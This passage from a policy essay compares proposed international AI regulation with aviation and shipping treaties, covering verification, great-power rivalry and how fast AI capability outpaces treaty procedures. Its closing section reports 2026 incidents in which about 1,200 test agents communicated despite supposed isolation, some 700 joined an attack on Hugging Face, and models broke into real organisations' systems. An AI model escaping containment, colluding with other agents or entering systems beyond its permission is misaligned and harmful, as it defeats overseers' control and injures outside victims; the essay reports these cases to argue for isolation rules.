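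Copying the right to opt out of a standard without also copying market exclusion would be dangerous, because a country could then reject every demanding rule and remain a member in good standing.

### Why AI is harder to regulate than ships or aircraft

ICAO and the IMO each regulate one industry, but banks, hospitals, schools and armies all use AI. Trager and colleagues' plan therefore covers only frontier models and large data centres, which would leave a bank's loan software to banking regulators. A narrow agency would be easier to run but might attract fewer members. Goldberg says in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that rich and developing countries see the risks of AI very differently. A country worried about jobs or access to technology has little reason to pay for inspections of frontier models it doesn't build.

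Software is also much easier to copy than an airliner. A thief who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it with far less computing power than the developer used to train it. Licences that require strong security before training begins would reduce the risk of theft, but they would not stop other developers from catching up. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost about $3 million three years later. Controlling a few developers would therefore hold back a dangerous capability for some years, after which many more firms could afford it.

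A promise not to train a certain model is about as hard to check as tankers' discharges at sea were, so outsiders may not notice a violation. Trager and colleagues suggest registering each AI chip under a unique number and requiring data centres to report large customers. Inspectors could check the register and the reports, as they check tankers' equipment. A developer might still split its training among several data centres that each fall below the threshold. The customer reports would help regulators notice this, but only in countries that had joined.

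When only a few companies and states lead in AI, agreement is simpler but a refusal does more damage. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes one race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, both restrained only by money and physical limits. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers share an interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and in safe aviation, but that their interests in AI diverge.

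Robinson argues that middle-sized countries can start a treaty and persuade the large ones later. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said that coalitions could act before all 193 members agreed. The landmine treaty began that way, but the United States, Russia and China have still not joined it. Middle-sized countries would have more influence if they restricted access to their markets, as the European Union did with its list of banned airlines. The signatories of the September appeal have not threatened to do so.

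AI's military value gives governments a reason to refuse an agreement, or to join one and cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that China wants arms control for AI because it intends to break the rules while American courts make American firms follow them. An article listed by Just Security disputes the related fear that slowing American AI would let China win the race, on the grounds that this fear rests on a misreading of what China can do. Neither argument settles whether China would cheat. An agreement that depends on inspection would better answer Dodge and Hochberg, because each side could stop complying if it found that the other had. If inspection is impossible, their objection still applies to any rule that requires its members to give up a military advantage.

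Trager and colleagues leave armies out of their scheme, which makes it easier to negotiate, but military AI would still pose a problem. Guterres said in July that "the same models and chips have moved into the battlefield". A government could shelter a developer from inspection by calling its work military.

Aviation also became safe partly by learning from crashes, but some people fear that a failure of advanced AI would leave nobody able to correct it. Testing before release and reports of near misses would let regulators learn from small failures. An essay in Persuasion calling for a moratorium argues that such tests and export controls fall far short of what superintelligence, as usually defined, would require.

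Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would ban dangerous AI research and verify compliance. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the plan, states could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, limited military strikes. This would suit the danger better than an ICAO-style agency if one failure could be final. But Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it doesn't exist. It would also require governments to give up far more than any aviation or shipping treaty did.

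### How fast rules and AI systems change

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by the longest task a system can complete in half of its attempts, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates, including one by the UK AI Security Institute that requires a higher success rate, are closer to four months.

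An international rule takes much longer than that. The table shows how much the length of tasks would grow while governments waited:

| Procedure | Time | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO standard, from the Council's vote to application | 8 months | 4 times | 2 times |
| Shipping amendment, from adoption to the earliest entry into force | 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |
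| ICAO standard, from proposal to application | 32 months | 256 times | 24 times |

If AI systems could do one-hour tasks when experts proposed a standard, then by the time it applied they would be doing tasks of more than six working weeks at the faster rate, or about three working days at the slower rate. Neither trend is certain to continue, and METR considers its current tests unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. But even the slower rate would leave a detailed standard badly out of date. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations.

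Governments can set up institutions faster than they usually write rules. IPS Journal cites as examples the International Energy Agency, created soon after the 1973 oil shock, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Both began as small groups of mostly like-minded countries that did not need a rival's consent. Trager and colleagues similarly suggested starting an AI organisation with a few countries and settling its structure within six months of a summit.

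A slow procedure would do less harm to goal-based rules like those for autonomous ships. Duties to test a model before release, report serious incidents and keep the weights secure could last for years, while a technical committee changed the tests every few months. The committee would need the power to do this without a vote of all the members, a power no state has yet offered to give an AI body.

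### Did the break-ins of 2026 act like a shipping disaster?

METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during faulty tests.

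These incidents changed the debate quickly, much as disasters at sea had done. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal came ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack and mentions such break-ins as a reason to act. By the end of September the White House had its accord and had agreed with China to hold talks.

But by December 2026 no government had called a conference to write a treaty. It may be too early to judge, because negotiators needed 21 months after the *Titanic* sank to agree on a text. There are also two reasons to doubt that these break-ins will lead to a treaty, as the sinking did.

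One difference is that shipwrecks drown people and cover beaches in oil, while an intrusion into a company's computers does no comparable visible damage. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that intangible harms and mixed civilian and military uses make leaders less eager to control information technologies, especially when controls would mean giving up a national advantage.

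The other is the position of the United States. American pressure after the tanker accidents of 1976 and 1977 helped bring about a treaty. In 2026 the United States again had the most important market, but its president opposed international regulation.

Even so, the break-ins exposed a specific fault: developers let agents with hacking skills reach outside systems during tests. Governments could correct this without limiting what anyone builds, by requiring developers to isolate such tests and warn the victims of any escape. Such a rule would be more like the lifeboat rules of 1914 than a ban on bombing. It would place some burden on the leading companies but would not give an advantage to a rival bound by the same rule.
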